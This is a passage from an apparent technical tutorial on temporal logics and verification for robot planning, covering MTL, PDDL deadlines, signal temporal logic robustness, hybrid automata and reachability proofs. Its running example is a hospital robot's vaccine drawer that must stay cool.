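|---|---|---|---|
| MTL | continuous time | undecidable | undecidable |
| MTL | events, infinite traces | undecidable | undecidable |
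| MTL | events, finite traces | decidable, non-primitive recursive | decidable, non-primitive recursive |
| Safety MTL | events, infinite traces | decidable, non-primitive recursive | decidable, non-elementary |
| MITL | continuous time | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| MTL with intervals that start at 0 or have no end | continuous time | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

"EXPSPACE" allows an exponential amount of memory. "Non-elementary" means that the computation grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, and "non-primitive recursive" means that it grows even faster. The decidability of MTL on finite traces therefore helps little in practice in the worst case.

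The 30-second rule belongs in the last row, where checking is in the same complexity class as for LTL. A hospital loses little by avoiding exact instants, since no motor can close a drawer after exactly 30 seconds. If exact instants are needed, the 2008 survey by Ouaknine and Worrell describes a larger logic that allows them in many common rules, and model checking remains EXPSPACE-complete. These complexity results don't apply to checking a single finite trace like Plan A's, which only requires comparing timestamps.

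### Actions that take time

In classical planning, actions are instantaneous. PDDL2.1, which Maria Fox and Derek Long published in 2003, added *durative actions*, which take time. Their conditions must hold at the start, at the end or throughout, and their effects occur at the start or end. For example, "hand over" might take 20 seconds, require a badge at the start and an open drawer throughout, and make "delivered" true at the end. A temporal plan lists each action with its start time and duration.

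Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri, in *Validating Domains and Plans for Temporal Planning*, use an example in which someone must mend two fuses by the light of one match. The match burns for 5 time units. Each fuse takes 2 and needs light throughout, and the person can mend only one at a time. One valid plan is:

| Action | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| light match | 2 | 7 |
| mend first fuse | 2.25 | 4.25 |
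| mend second fuse | 4.75 | 6.75 |

If the second repair starts at 5.1, it ends at 7.1, after the match has gone out, so the plan is invalid. The order of the starts alone would not distinguish this plan from a valid one.

Recent planners use the same kind of action for larger problems. *ScheduleStream* (2025) plans for robots with several arms that move at the same time. While an arm moves, its state is "somewhere along this trajectory", and the movement's duration depends on the trajectory. *A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response* (2026) tests one planner that reads PDDL2.1 and another that reads ANML, a language in which conditions and effects can apply at any point during an action. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (2026) splits each durative action into an instantaneous start and end, with a condition that must hold in between. Durations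 can be fixed or vary within limits. *Implementing Metric Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2026) instead adds time intervals to the temporal operators of a logic programming language.

### Deadlines in PDDL3

PDDL3 has four constraints with explicit times. The definitions below are from *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017).

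| Constraint | When a timed trace satisfies it | In MTL |
|---|---|---|
| within t φ | φ is true in some state no later than time t | F[0,t] φ |
| always-within t φ ψ | every state with φ has ψ then or at most t later | G(φ → F[0,t] ψ) |
| hold-during u v φ | φ is true from time u until just before v | G[u,v) φ |
| hold-after t φ | φ is true in some state after time t | F(t,∞) φ |

If the plan ends too early for one of the last two, φ must be true in the plan's final state. The 30-second rule becomes (always-within 30 (open) (closed)).

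The names *hold-after* and *within* are misleading. *Hold-after*, as defined here, requires only that φ hold in some later state, not from time t onward. (within 60 (docked)) is satisfied even if the robot reaches its dock after 50 seconds and immediately leaves. Marzal and colleagues note that PDDL3 cannot require the robot to arrive by a deadline and then stay, because that would mean putting *always* inside *within*.

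*Hold-during* has a clause for the state the system is already in at time u. Suppose the drawer must be closed from 20 to 25 seconds, but it opens at 12 and stays open until 42. No event occurs between 20 and 25, so a check of events alone would miss the violation, which the extra clause catches.

Deadlines can also save a planner work. In one of Marzal and colleagues' examples, a truck needs at least 20 time units to reach its destination and 2 more to unload. Their planner can therefore reject a deadline of 20 before it starts searching.

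### Checking the planning model

A wrong duration or a missing condition in the planning model can make every resulting plan unreliable. Cimatti and colleagues look for such errors by translating the model into a version of LTL with variables for rational numbers. Each step of the trace is a moment when something happens. One variable stores the current time, and others store each action's starting time and duration. A model checker can then answer questions such as:

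- Can this action ever take place?
- Can these two actions overlap?
- Is this plan valid?
- Is there a way to complete this partial plan?

The logic is undecidable in general, so the model checker may not find an answer. In tests, it proved that the actions were executable in all domains of the 2014 planning competition, but it could not handle full planning problems of competition size. The translation also assumes that an action never overlaps with another copy of itself. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (2025) makes the same assumption to keep temporal planning decidable.

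If deadlines are too tight, no valid plan exists. Confirming this is harder than confirming that a plan is valid, which anyone can do by simulating the plan. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) represents actions as automata and provides certificates of unsolvability, so that users need not trust the planner.

### Checking every permitted timing

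Many schedules leave some times open. Such a *flexible* schedule is a set of constraints on times, and every solution of the constraints is a possible execution. For example, suppose that once the drawer is open, the handover takes 20 to 28 seconds, and closing the drawer then takes 1.5 to 2.5 seconds.

| Timing | Handover | Closing | Drawer open for | 30-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 20 | 1.5 | 21.5 s | holds |
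| Middle | 24 | 2 | 26 s | holds |
| Longest | 28 | 2.5 | 30.5 s | fails |

A simulation with average durations would miss the violation. Checking only the extreme values can also miss violations. Suppose one robot occupies a narrow corridor from second 100 to second 110, and another enters sometime between seconds 90 and 120 and needs five seconds to pass through. The robots don't collide if the second one enters at 90 or 120, but they do if it enters at 105.

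A model checker can check all these cases if the engineer turns the schedule into a timed automaton with the permitted ranges as clock conditions. The checker then searches for a timing that violates the rule. Finding one timing that satisfies the rule is not enough, because the nurse decides how long the handover takes. Cimatti and colleagues leave such uncontrollable durations to future work.

When the schedule has fixed times, the same concern becomes how much timing error the plan can tolerate. If the opening and the closing can each happen up to δ seconds early or late, the drawer may stay open up to 2δ seconds longer than planned. With δ = 0.2, the planned open time should be at most 29.6 seconds. The trace in the first table satisfies the formula but has no tolerance for timing error.

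## Rules on measured quantities: signal temporal logic

The 30-second rule limits how long the vaccine drawer stays open, but not how warm it gets. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, can express both limits. In STL a trace is a *signal*, which gives the value of every measured quantity at each moment. The atomic propositions are inequalities on those values, and the temporal operators take time intervals as in MTL. The temperature rule is

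G(T ≤ 8),

where T is the drawer's temperature in °C.

A later paper by Maler and Ničković has an example that mixes a continuous signal x with an on-off trigger. The size of x must always stay below 6. Whenever the trigger comes on, the size of x must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300:

G(−6 < x < 6) ∧ G(trigger → F[0,600] G[0,300] (−1 < x < 1)).

The second half is the "get there by a deadline and then stay" pattern that PDDL3 cannot express. *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics* (Desai, Dreossi and Seshia, 2017) uses *until* for one leg of a drone's flight. The drone must stay within a distance ε of the straight line to its next waypoint until it is within ε of the waypoint, and it must get there within t seconds.

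### The drawer's temperature

Suppose the drawer is at 5 °C when it opens in a 20 °C room. After t seconds its temperature is

T(t) = 20 − 15e^(−0.01t).

The temperature passes 8 °C at 22.3 seconds and reaches 8.89 °C at 30 seconds. In the timed trace of Plan A, the drawer closes exactly 30 seconds after it opens, so the trace meets the 30-second rule but breaks the temperature rule.

A yes-or-no answer does not show that the drawer was less than a degree too warm. *Robustness*, written ρ, is a signed number that does. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, define it recursively. Each inequality is written as f ≥ 0, and *and* and *or* become minimum and maximum:

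| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | the value of f at t |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the largest value, over t′ from t + a to t + b, of min(ρ(φ₂, t′), smallest ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t up to t′) |

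For the temperature rule, f is 8 − T, and *always* takes the smallest value of f. A 30-second opening therefore has robustness 8 − 8.89 = −0.89. A 15-second opening peaks at 7.09 °C and has robustness +0.91.

### What the number guarantees

A signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. If the robustness is zero, the signal may satisfy or violate the formula. For example, if a drawer's temperature peaks at exactly 8 °C, the robustness is zero for both G(T ≤ 8) and G(T < 8), but the signal satisfies the first formula and violates the second.

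Fainekos and Pappas prove that the verdict stays the same for any signal that always differs from the original by less than |ρ|. If the thermometer is never off by more than 0.5 °C, the 15-second opening therefore satisfies the rule and the 30-second opening breaks it, despite the error.

The true margin can be larger than ρ. In one example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0, and the formula requires it always to lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move by almost 2 in either direction and stay within at least one range, but the recursive definition computes a margin for each range separately and takes the larger, which gives max(1, 1) = 1. Fainekos and Pappas also prove that ρ equals the true margin when a formula is satisfied and, like the temperature rule, is built only from *and* and *always*, with negation applied only to atomic propositions.

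### What happens between readings

A real thermometer gives readings, not a continuous curve. Suppose the drawer opens for 30 seconds and then cools at 0.1 °C per second once it is shut. A thermometer that takes a reading every 20 seconds records:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 5.00 | 7.72 | 7.89 |
| 8 − T | 3.00 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The drawer was above 8 °C from 22.3 to 38.9 seconds, but this was between two readings, so the robustness of these readings is +0.11 and the trace seems to pass.

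Fainekos and Pappas make the inference valid by using a bound E(d) on how much the signal can change in d seconds. If readings are at most Δ seconds apart and their robustness is above E(Δ), the continuous signal satisfies the formula too. The open drawer warms fastest at the start, at 0.01 × (20 − 5) = 0.15 °C per second, so E(d) = 0.15d.

| Opening | Time between readings | Robustness of the readings | E(Δ) | Conclusion |
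|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 20 s | +0.11 | 3.00 | none |
| 15 s | 20 s | +1.41 | 3.00 | none |
| 15 s | 5 s | +0.91 | 0.75 | the rule holds |
| 30 s | 5 s | −0.89 | 0.75 | the rule fails |

The last row doesn't need the bound, since a single accurate reading above 8 °C already violates an *always* rule.

The bound has to come from physics, or from much denser measurements. An engineer who estimated it from the readings at 0 and 20 seconds would get an average of 0.136 °C per second, which is too low. The right figure in a 30 °C room would be 0.25 °C per second.

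Formulas with time intervals also need enough readings. If no reading falls between 1 and 2 seconds, G[1,2] φ is true of the readings whatever φ is. For formulas without exact instants, Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by keeping the time between readings below a third of the shortest interval in the formula, and they also tighten its intervals slightly. These methods check a single signal. Proving the rule for every starting temperature and disturbance takes other methods.

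### Planning for higher robustness

A planner can maximise robustness or constrain it to stay above zero. One method is to solve a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes an encoding with a real variable ρ and binary variables that record whether the formula holds at each time step. In a simplified version, the temperature rule needs only the inequality ρ ≤ 8 − T_k for each step k, and the robustness is the largest ρ that satisfies all of these inequalities.

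*Eventually* is harder because ρ has to fit only one step, which the solver must choose. For F(T ≤ 4), each step gets a binary variable z_k, at least one of which must be 1, and the inequality

ρ ≤ 4 − T_k + M(1 − z_k).

M is large enough that the inequality has no effect when z_k is 0. If the dynamics and the inequalities are linear, a solver can find the best plan and compute its robustness exactly. But the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables, and a long plan with several *eventually* or *until* operators has many of them.

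The other main method follows gradients. If the drawer starts at T₀ instead of 5 °C, its temperature after a 30-second opening is 20 − (20 − T₀)e^(−0.3). Each degree of extra cooling beforehand therefore raises the robustness by 0.74, and shortening the opening by a second raises it by about 0.11. Cooling the drawer to 3 °C before opening it changes the robustness from −0.89 to +0.59. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) explains that software can compute such gradients automatically, back to a policy's actions, if the dynamics model is differentiable.

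Minimum and maximum make this awkward. Only the worst moment affects a minimum, so the gradient jumps whenever a different moment becomes the worst. Planners therefore replace both operations with smooth approximations. A common one for the maximum is *log-sum-exp*,

(1/β) log(e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βz_m)),

which gets closer to the true maximum as β grows.

### When smoothing hides a violation

Log-sum-exp is never below the true maximum of the m values, and it is too high by (log m)/β when they are all equal. It can therefore be positive when every value is negative.

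*SparseMax-dSTL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated wheeled robot that must stay out of a red zone until it is in a green one. On the test path, the robot cuts 1.5 cm into the red zone and is then in the green zone for the whole two-second window in which it has to be there. All 21 time steps in the window give the same value, −0.015 metres, so the error of log-sum-exp is as large as it can be, and the smoothed robustness is +0.024. When Damera and colleagues asked an optimiser for the path of least effort with smoothed robustness of at least zero, it returned one that cuts 5.8 cm into the red zone.

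Subtracting (log m)/β from the maximum makes the method *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a violating path. But log-sum-exp still gives every time step some weight in the gradient. If the robot waits just outside the red zone for a long time, the many harmless steps of the wait take weight away from the few that need to change. Damera and colleagues propose an alternative based on *sparsemax*, which gives weight only to steps that are nearly as bad as the worst one.

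| Smoothing | Robustness of the test path (true value −0.015) | Weight on the violating steps, 3 s wait | Same, 130 s wait | True robustness of the optimised path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-sum-exp | +0.024 | 0.68 | 0.19 | −0.058 |
| Corrected log-sum-exp | −0.076 | 0.68 | 0.19 | +0.045 |
| Sparsemax | −0.110 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.087 |

Sparsemax is also the most conservative of the three, so it may reject good plans where space is tight. In a second test, with a simulated robot arm, 3 of 32 sparsemax runs on the longest task never met the optimiser's own constraint. Sparsemax gives no weight to steps far from the worst one, so the optimiser cannot detect when one of them is about to become critical. The soundness proof covers only the sampled time steps, so a path can still cross a zone between two of them.

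### Units, scales and hidden behaviour

The robustness of the temperature rule is in degrees. If the hospital adds a rule about keeping a minimum distance from people, *and* takes the smaller of a number of degrees and a number of metres. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) warns that a formula that mixes units like this has a robustness without a direct physical meaning, and suggests dividing each quantity by its normal operating range. The sign stays correct either way, but the ranking of two trips can change:

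| | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Higher robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature margin | 1.0 °C | 0.6 °C | |
| Distance margin | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | |
| Robustness in degrees and metres | 0.5 | 0.6 | Trip 2 |
| Robustness in degrees and centimetres | 1.0 | 0.6 | Trip 1 |
| Margins divided by 6 °C and 2 m | 0.17 | 0.10 | Trip 1 |
| Margins divided by 3 °C and 4 m | 0.13 | 0.20 | Trip 2 |

Scaling removes the units, but someone still has to choose the ranges. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), a paper on finding inputs that make a system violate its requirements, notes that scaling can change which of two signals looks closer to a violation. Choosing the ranges determines how many degrees count the same as a metre, and the people responsible for the vaccines should probably make that decision rather than whoever writes the planner.

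Even in a single unit, robustness depends on one moment. A drawer that reaches 7.9 °C once and a drawer that stays at 7.9 °C all day both have robustness +0.1. For *eventually*, robustness depends on the best moment. If the rule is F(T ≤ 3), a drawer that cools to 1 °C for a second has robustness +2, even if it is at 15 °C for the rest of the day.

Donzé and Maler show that robustness also may not reflect how close a signal comes to missing a deadline. They compare three signals that must rise above zero during some interval. One is positive for much of the interval, one spikes briefly, and one becomes positive just before the interval ends. All three reach the same maximum, so they have the same robustness, but a slight delay would make the third signal fail. Donzé and Maler therefore define *time robustness*, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes.

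A planner that maximises robustness may also violate requirements that the formula leaves out. For example, G(T ≤ 8) gives a drawer that stays at −10 °C a robustness of +18, although freezing ruins many vaccines. Adding a lower limit of 2 °C reduces the highest possible robustness to +3, which a drawer achieves by staying at 5 °C.

### Robustness in learned planners

Several systems from 2026 use STL to direct robots with learned behaviour. *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026) starts with a *diffusion policy*, a neural network that turns random noise into a sequence of actions in small steps. A second network, the *world model*, predicts the states the actions will lead to. At each step, the method computes the robustness of the predicted states and nudges the actions in the direction that increases it, without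 retraining the policy.

The task was to put a can in a box without tilting the can more than 5°. Over 50 simulated runs, guidance cut the share of runs that broke this rule from 84% to 4%, and every run still completed the task. Generating several action sequences and keeping the one with the highest robustness only cut it to 82%. This is one task with one simple rule, but the difference suggests that the policy rarely generated a motion that kept the can level, so there was seldom a good one to select.

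The rule's scale would cause problems in a larger formula. Zoellner and colleagues wrote the rule as a limit on the cosine of the tilt, so a perfectly upright can has robustness 1 − cos 5° ≈ 0.004. If one added a distance rule in metres with *and*, the robustness of the combined formula could never exceed 0.004, and clearance beyond 4 millimetres would not increase it.

In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a policy to take an STL formula as an input. They adapted a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They used robustness to sort recorded flights into clear successes and clear violations of each formula. They first trained the model to imitate the successes, then used matched pairs to train it to prefer a success over a violation. In simulated drone flights, the model satisfied the formulas 24.8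 to 40.7 percentage points more often than the original model, and success at the ordinary task fell by at most 1.8 points. Some of the formulas tested were not in the training data. The method does not check a flight before the drone makes it, so it cannot guarantee that the drone will satisfy the formula.

In *STeP*, by Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), a vision-language model turns an instruction in everyday language into a formula, and a conventional controller picks motions that score well on it. On 49 combinations of a task and a constraint, STeP completed the task safely in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model. The gap isn't due to STL alone, because STeP also gets explicit object positions and a motion planner. In a fairer comparison, with a similar model-based system that lacked the specification, STeP's rate of safe success on real tabletop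 tasks was up to 45 percentage points higher.

STeP's controller smooths the minimum with a weighted average, which is never below the true minimum. Suppose a hand is 1 cm inside a forbidden zone at one time step and 5 cm outside it at nine others. With STeP's setting of β = 30 and distances in metres, the smoothed value is about +2.6 cm, despite the violation. A separate monitor evaluates robustness as the robot moves. After a violation, it reports which requirement failed, when and by how much, and the vision-language model uses this report to replan.

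Some conditions, such as "the block is in the drawer", are either true or false and have no useful margin, so their robustness gives a planner little guidance on which way to move. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) therefore trains a network to predict which of these outcomes will follow from a proposed sequence of actions. It uses an automaton for an LTL formula to score the proposals by these predictions, and reserves robustness for safety constraints on quantities such as distance.

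## Proving a rule for every continuous trajectory

Checking a recorded temperature signal shows whether the temperature rule held during one opening of the drawer. The hospital wants the rule to hold for every opening the robot could make, from any permitted starting temperature and for any permitted length of time. Simulations cannot cover all of these openings because there are infinitely many. A proof needs a model in which the temperature follows a differential equation while the drawer switches between open and shut. Engineers call a system that mixes continuous change with discrete switches a *hybrid system*.

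### Hybrid automata

The variables of a timed automaton can only measure time. A *hybrid automaton* allows other continuous variables as well. In Thomas Henzinger's standard definition from 1996, it has finitely many real-valued variables and a finite graph of *modes* connected by *switches*. Each mode has a flow condition, which constrains how fast the variables change, and an invariant, which must hold while the system is in that mode. Each switch has a jump condition, which constrains the variables' values before and after the switch.

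Let T be the drawer's temperature in °C and t the number of seconds since it last opened. T′ and t′ are their rates of change.

| Mode | Flow | Invariant | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooling | T′ = −0.1, t′ = 0 | T ≥ 4 | to *holding* if T = 4; to *open* if T ≤ 5, setting t to 0 |
| holding | T′ = 0, t′ = 0 | none | to *open*, setting t to 0 |
| open | T′ = 0.01(20 − T), t′ = 1 | t ≤ 20 | to *cooling* |

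The system starts in *holding* at 4 °C. A jump condition permits a switch without forcing it, so the drawer may shut after 3 seconds or 17. Only the invariant forces a switch, by requiring the system to leave *open* when t reaches 20.

### Processes and events in PDDL+

Fox and Long (2006), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, brought such models into planning with a language called PDDL+. It separates what the planner does from what the world does. The planner chooses *actions*. A *process* changes quantities continuously while its preconditions hold, and an *event* makes an instantaneous change as soon as its preconditions become true. Here is the open drawer:

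```
(:action open-drawer
  :precondition (and (shut) (badged) (<= (temp) 5))
  :effect (and (open) (not (shut)) (assign (clock) 0)))

(:process warming
  :precondition (open)
  :effect (and
    (increase (temp) (* #t (* 0.01 (- 20 (temp)))))
    (increase (clock) (* #t 1))))

(:event auto-shut
  :precondition (and (open) (>= (clock) 20))
  :effect (and (shut) (not (open))))
```

The symbol #t marks a change over time, so the first line of the process's effect means T′ = 0.01(20 − T). A second process would cool the shut drawer.

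A PDDL+ plan lists only actions and their times. If it contains "12.0: open-drawer" and nothing else, the drawer still shuts at 32.0, because the event fires without the planner choosing it. Fox and Long define this behaviour by translating the planning problem into a hybrid automaton, where both actions and events become switches. Switches are normally optional, so Fox and Long add a *time-slip* variable that grows whenever an event's preconditions are true, and an invariant that requires it to stay at zero, so no time can pass until the event has fired. The translation also blocks every action while an event is due.

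A checker must therefore work out what happens between the actions. In one of Fox and Long's examples, the battery of a planetary lander must never fall below a safety threshold. Its charge is lowest, at about 20%, 2.95 hours after dawn, when solar power catches up with demand. No action starts or ends at that moment, and the charge is well above the minimum when the activity starts and when it ends.

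One event can also trigger another at the same instant. Fox and Long use such cascades to encode an arbitrary computer program, so that a plan with a single action is valid if and only if the program halts. Therefore, no algorithm can determine the validity of every PDDL+ plan. If the model has no cascades and its quantities follow polynomials or certain exponentials, numerical simulation works well, and the plan validator VAL uses it.

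Zeno behaviour, in which infinitely many events occur in a finite time, is another difficulty. If a drawer bounces off its latch and each bounce lasts half as long as the one before, a simulator that steps from event to event never gets past the bouncing. The model has no states beyond it either, so the analysis misses a violation ten seconds later. The modeller has to specify what happens after the bouncing, for example by treating very short bounces as a stop. Excluding Zeno runs from the analysis doesn't help, because the drawer's later behaviour would still be missing.

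### Which questions an algorithm can answer

Checking a safety rule means determining whether the automaton can reach an unsafe state. No algorithm can do this for all hybrid automata. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) found that the boundary between the automata for which an algorithm exists and those for which none does lies close to *initialized rectangular automata*. "Rectangular" means that each condition limits each variable separately to an interval. For instance, the flow condition of a water tank might let the level rise at any rate from 1 to 3 cm per second, but could not make that rate depend on the level. "Initialized" means that whenever a variable's flow condition changes, the variable gets a new value from a fixed interval.

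For this class, reachability is decidable in PSPACE. Henzinger and colleagues translate an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, essentially by tracking a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Small extensions make reachability undecidable, even for timed automata with just one *stopwatch*, a clock that can pause and keep its value. A rule that the drawer may be open for at most 60 seconds a day in total needs a stopwatch.

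The drawer's automaton is outside the decidable class because the drawer's warming rate depends on its temperature, and because opening the drawer changes that rate without resetting the temperature. Fox and Long find that the lander's battery has the second problem too, since its charge must carry over each time the charging rate changes.

One workaround is to make the model less precise. Between 4 and 20 °C, the open drawer warms at a rate from 0 to 0.16 °C per second, so the flow condition can be that interval. When the drawer opens, the model can replace the exact temperature with any value from 4 to 5 °C. If shutting is treated the same way, the model is initialized and rectangular, and it still contains every trajectory of the original. But it also contains one that warms at 0.16 °C per second for the full 20 seconds and reaches 8.2 °C, while the real drawer never gets above 7.72 °C.

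### Enclosing the reachable states

Most reachability tools accept this kind of imprecision and try to keep it small. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) notes that even for linear systems, the exact set of reachable states is generally not computable. Tools instead compute an *over-approximation*, a larger set that encloses the exact one. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, no trajectory reaches one. If it does contain unsafe states, the check is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach any of them. *Power System CBFs* (2026), which verifies controllers for power grids this way, calls its certificate "sound and one-sided".

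Shorter time steps usually tighten the enclosure. For the open drawer, a simple method keeps a lower and an upper limit on the temperature. In each step it raises the upper limit at the fastest rate possible anywhere in the current range, and the lower limit at the slowest. After 20 seconds, the upper limits are:

| Steps | Start between 4 and 5 °C | Start between 2 and 5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| one of 20 s | 8.200 °C | 8.600 °C |
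| two of 10 s | 8.066 °C | 8.468 °C |
| four of 5 s | 7.995 °C | 8.397 °C |

Four steps are enough to prove the rule for the narrow starting range, but no number of steps can prove it for the wide range because the limit never falls below 8.32 °C. The method combines the temperature of the warmest drawer with the warming rate of the coldest, although no drawer has both. Treating 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5 °C separately solves the problem but takes three times as much work.

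The precision a proof needs depends on how close the trajectories come to the unsafe states, so it is hard to know in advance. The 2026 paper on linear systems therefore doesn't fix the step size or the permitted error beforehand. Its method is designed only to settle the safety question as fast as possible.

When an enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, an engineer can search for an actual trajectory that enters them. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) call this search *falsification* in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. Finding such a trajectory proves that the system is unsafe. Falsification can't prove safety, so if it finds nothing and the enclosure is too loose, the engineer still doesn't know whether the system is safe.

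### A proof without solving the equation

*Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems* (Platzer, 2008) gave rules for proving such properties symbolically. Differential dynamic logic (dL) describes a hybrid system as a program α that can assign values, test conditions, choose between branches, repeat itself and follow differential equations. The program x′ = f(x) & Q follows the equation x′ = f(x) for any length of time during which Q stays true.

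The box formula [α]φ is true in a state if φ holds after every run of α from that state. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩φ requires only one such run. Since a differential equation may stop at any moment, the box covers the whole trajectory and not just its end. The temperature rule for one opening is

T ≤ 5 ∧ t = 0 → [T′ = 0.01(20 − T), t′ = 1 & t ≤ 20] T ≤ 8.

This equation has a simple solution, the exponential curve used earlier to compute robustness. Many equations don't have one, so a proof that doesn't use the solution is useful.

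1. Since t starts at 0 and t′ = 1, t is never negative.
2. A drawer at 5 °C warms at 0.15 °C per second, which suggests the bound T ≤ 5 + 0.15t. Let e = 5 + 0.15t − T be the gap between the two sides. At the start e = 5 − T, which is at least 0.
3. The gap changes at the rate e′ = 0.15 − 0.01(20 − T) = 0.01(T − 5). Replacing T by 5 + 0.15t − e gives e′ = 0.0015t − 0.01e, and because t ≥ 0, e′ ≥ −0.01e.
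4. A gap that starts at 0 or above and obeys e′ ≥ −0.01e never becomes negative, so T ≤ 5 + 0.15t throughout.
5. Since t ≤ 20, T ≤ 5 + 0.15 × 20 = 8.

Step 4 carries most of the weight. It would be easier if the gap never shrank, but it does: at 4 °C, e′ is −0.01. What saves the proof is that the gap loses at most 1% of its current size per second, so it can fall towards zero without crossing it. Platzer and Tan (2018), in *Differential Equation Axiomatization*, derive the general rule with a *differential ghost*, an invented variable that exists only for the proof. Here the ghost is y, which starts at 1 and obeys y′ = 0.01y, so it stays positive. By the product rule,

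(ey)′ = e′y + ey′ ≥ −0.01ey + 0.01ey = 0.

The product ey therefore never decreases. It starts at 0 or above and y is positive, so e can't become negative.

Platzer and Tan also prove that for polynomial differential equations, their rules can prove or refute any proposed invariant made of polynomial equations and inequalities. The difficult part is finding an invariant that is strong enough. The bound 5 + 0.15t is barely strong enough. If the drawer stays open for 20.2 seconds, the bound gives 8.03 °C and the proof fails, although the real temperature is about 7.74 °C. A failed proof, like an enclosure that is too large, does not establish a violation.

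A proof can also show that a system can violate a rule. For example, the claim that the temperature can exceed 8 °C is the diamond formula ⟨α⟩ T > 8. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, show that every true claim of this kind has a proof if its inequalities are strict where the formula asserts something and non-strict where it assumes something. This condition excludes claims that are true only at a single exact value, such as "the temperature can reach exactly 8 °C and go no higher". They argue that the exclusion matters little in practice, since no controller can verify a real number to infinitely many decimal places.

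The drawer proof has several premises:

- The drawer is at 5 °C or below when it opens.
- It is shut again within 20 seconds.
- The room is no warmer than 20 °C.
- The drawer warms no faster than the equation allows, so nobody puts a warm box in it.
- One number describes the temperature of all the vaccines, including those nearest the front.

The theorem does not cover a 30 °C room, so it remains true even though a drawer there that starts at 5 °C reaches 9.5 °C after 20 seconds. The proof also depends on the correctness of the software that checks it. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) reduces this dependence by verifying the dL prover KeYmaera X in a second prover, Isabelle/HOL.

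### Replacing a continuous system with a finite one

A long mission with many rules is easier to check with an ordinary LTL or CTL model checker, which needs finitely many states. A *finite abstraction* divides the continuous states into cells and treats each cell as one state. All points in a cell must have the same label, so 8 °C must be a boundary between cells. The usual construction draws an arrow from one cell to another if some point in the first can move to a point in the second.

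Every real trace then has a matching trace in the abstraction, which may also have extra traces. Any safety or liveness rule that holds for all traces of the abstraction therefore holds for all real ones. A counterexample, however, may be spurious, because it may be one of the extra traces. Suppose the cells are "up to 5 °C", "5 to 8 °C" and "above 8 °C". The abstraction has an arrow from the second to the third because a drawer left open long enough does get that warm. The model checker therefore reports a violation, even though the 20-second limit rules it out. Dividing the cells by time since opening as well as temperature can remove this false violation.

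If the abstraction shows that something is possible, the real robot may still be unable to do it. Suppose the robot is on the ward with 10 to 15% of its battery left, and it needs 8% to reach the corridor and another 8% to get from there to its dock. It would reach the corridor with 2 to 7%, which is too little to get to the dock. But the abstraction has one cell for a robot in the corridor with up to 10%, and because a robot with 8 to 10% could reach the dock, the abstraction includes a path from the ward to the dock.

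| Move | Why the abstraction has an arrow | What a real robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| ward to corridor | Any robot with 10–15% can make it. | It arrives with 2–7%. |
| corridor to dock | A robot with 9% could make it. | It needs 8% and is stranded. |

The abstraction satisfies EF docked, but no real robot that starts in the ward cell can reach the dock. Each arrow is correct for some point in its starting cell, but no single trajectory follows both arrows. The dock rule, AG EF docked, includes an EF claim, so checking it on this abstraction proves nothing about the robot. If we draw an arrow only when every point in the first cell can move into the second, a proof of EF docked carries over to the robot, but proofs of rules about all traces no longer do. The clock regions of timed automata preserve both kinds of rule because all points in a region allow the same moves.

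An over-approximate abstraction can contain plans that no continuous trajectory follows, so a planner that finds a plan still has to find a trajectory for it, and may fail. The number of cells is also an obstacle. With ten divisions per variable, six variables give a million cells and twelve give a trillion. Wolff (2014), in *Control of Dynamical Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, put the practical limit at fewer than six continuous dimensions, while a quadrotor needs more than ten. He avoided computing the abstraction. Instead, he used the automaton for the LTL formula to split a mission into smaller problems of finding a trajectory from one region to another, and solved those directly on the continuous system.

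### Checking that reality still fits the model

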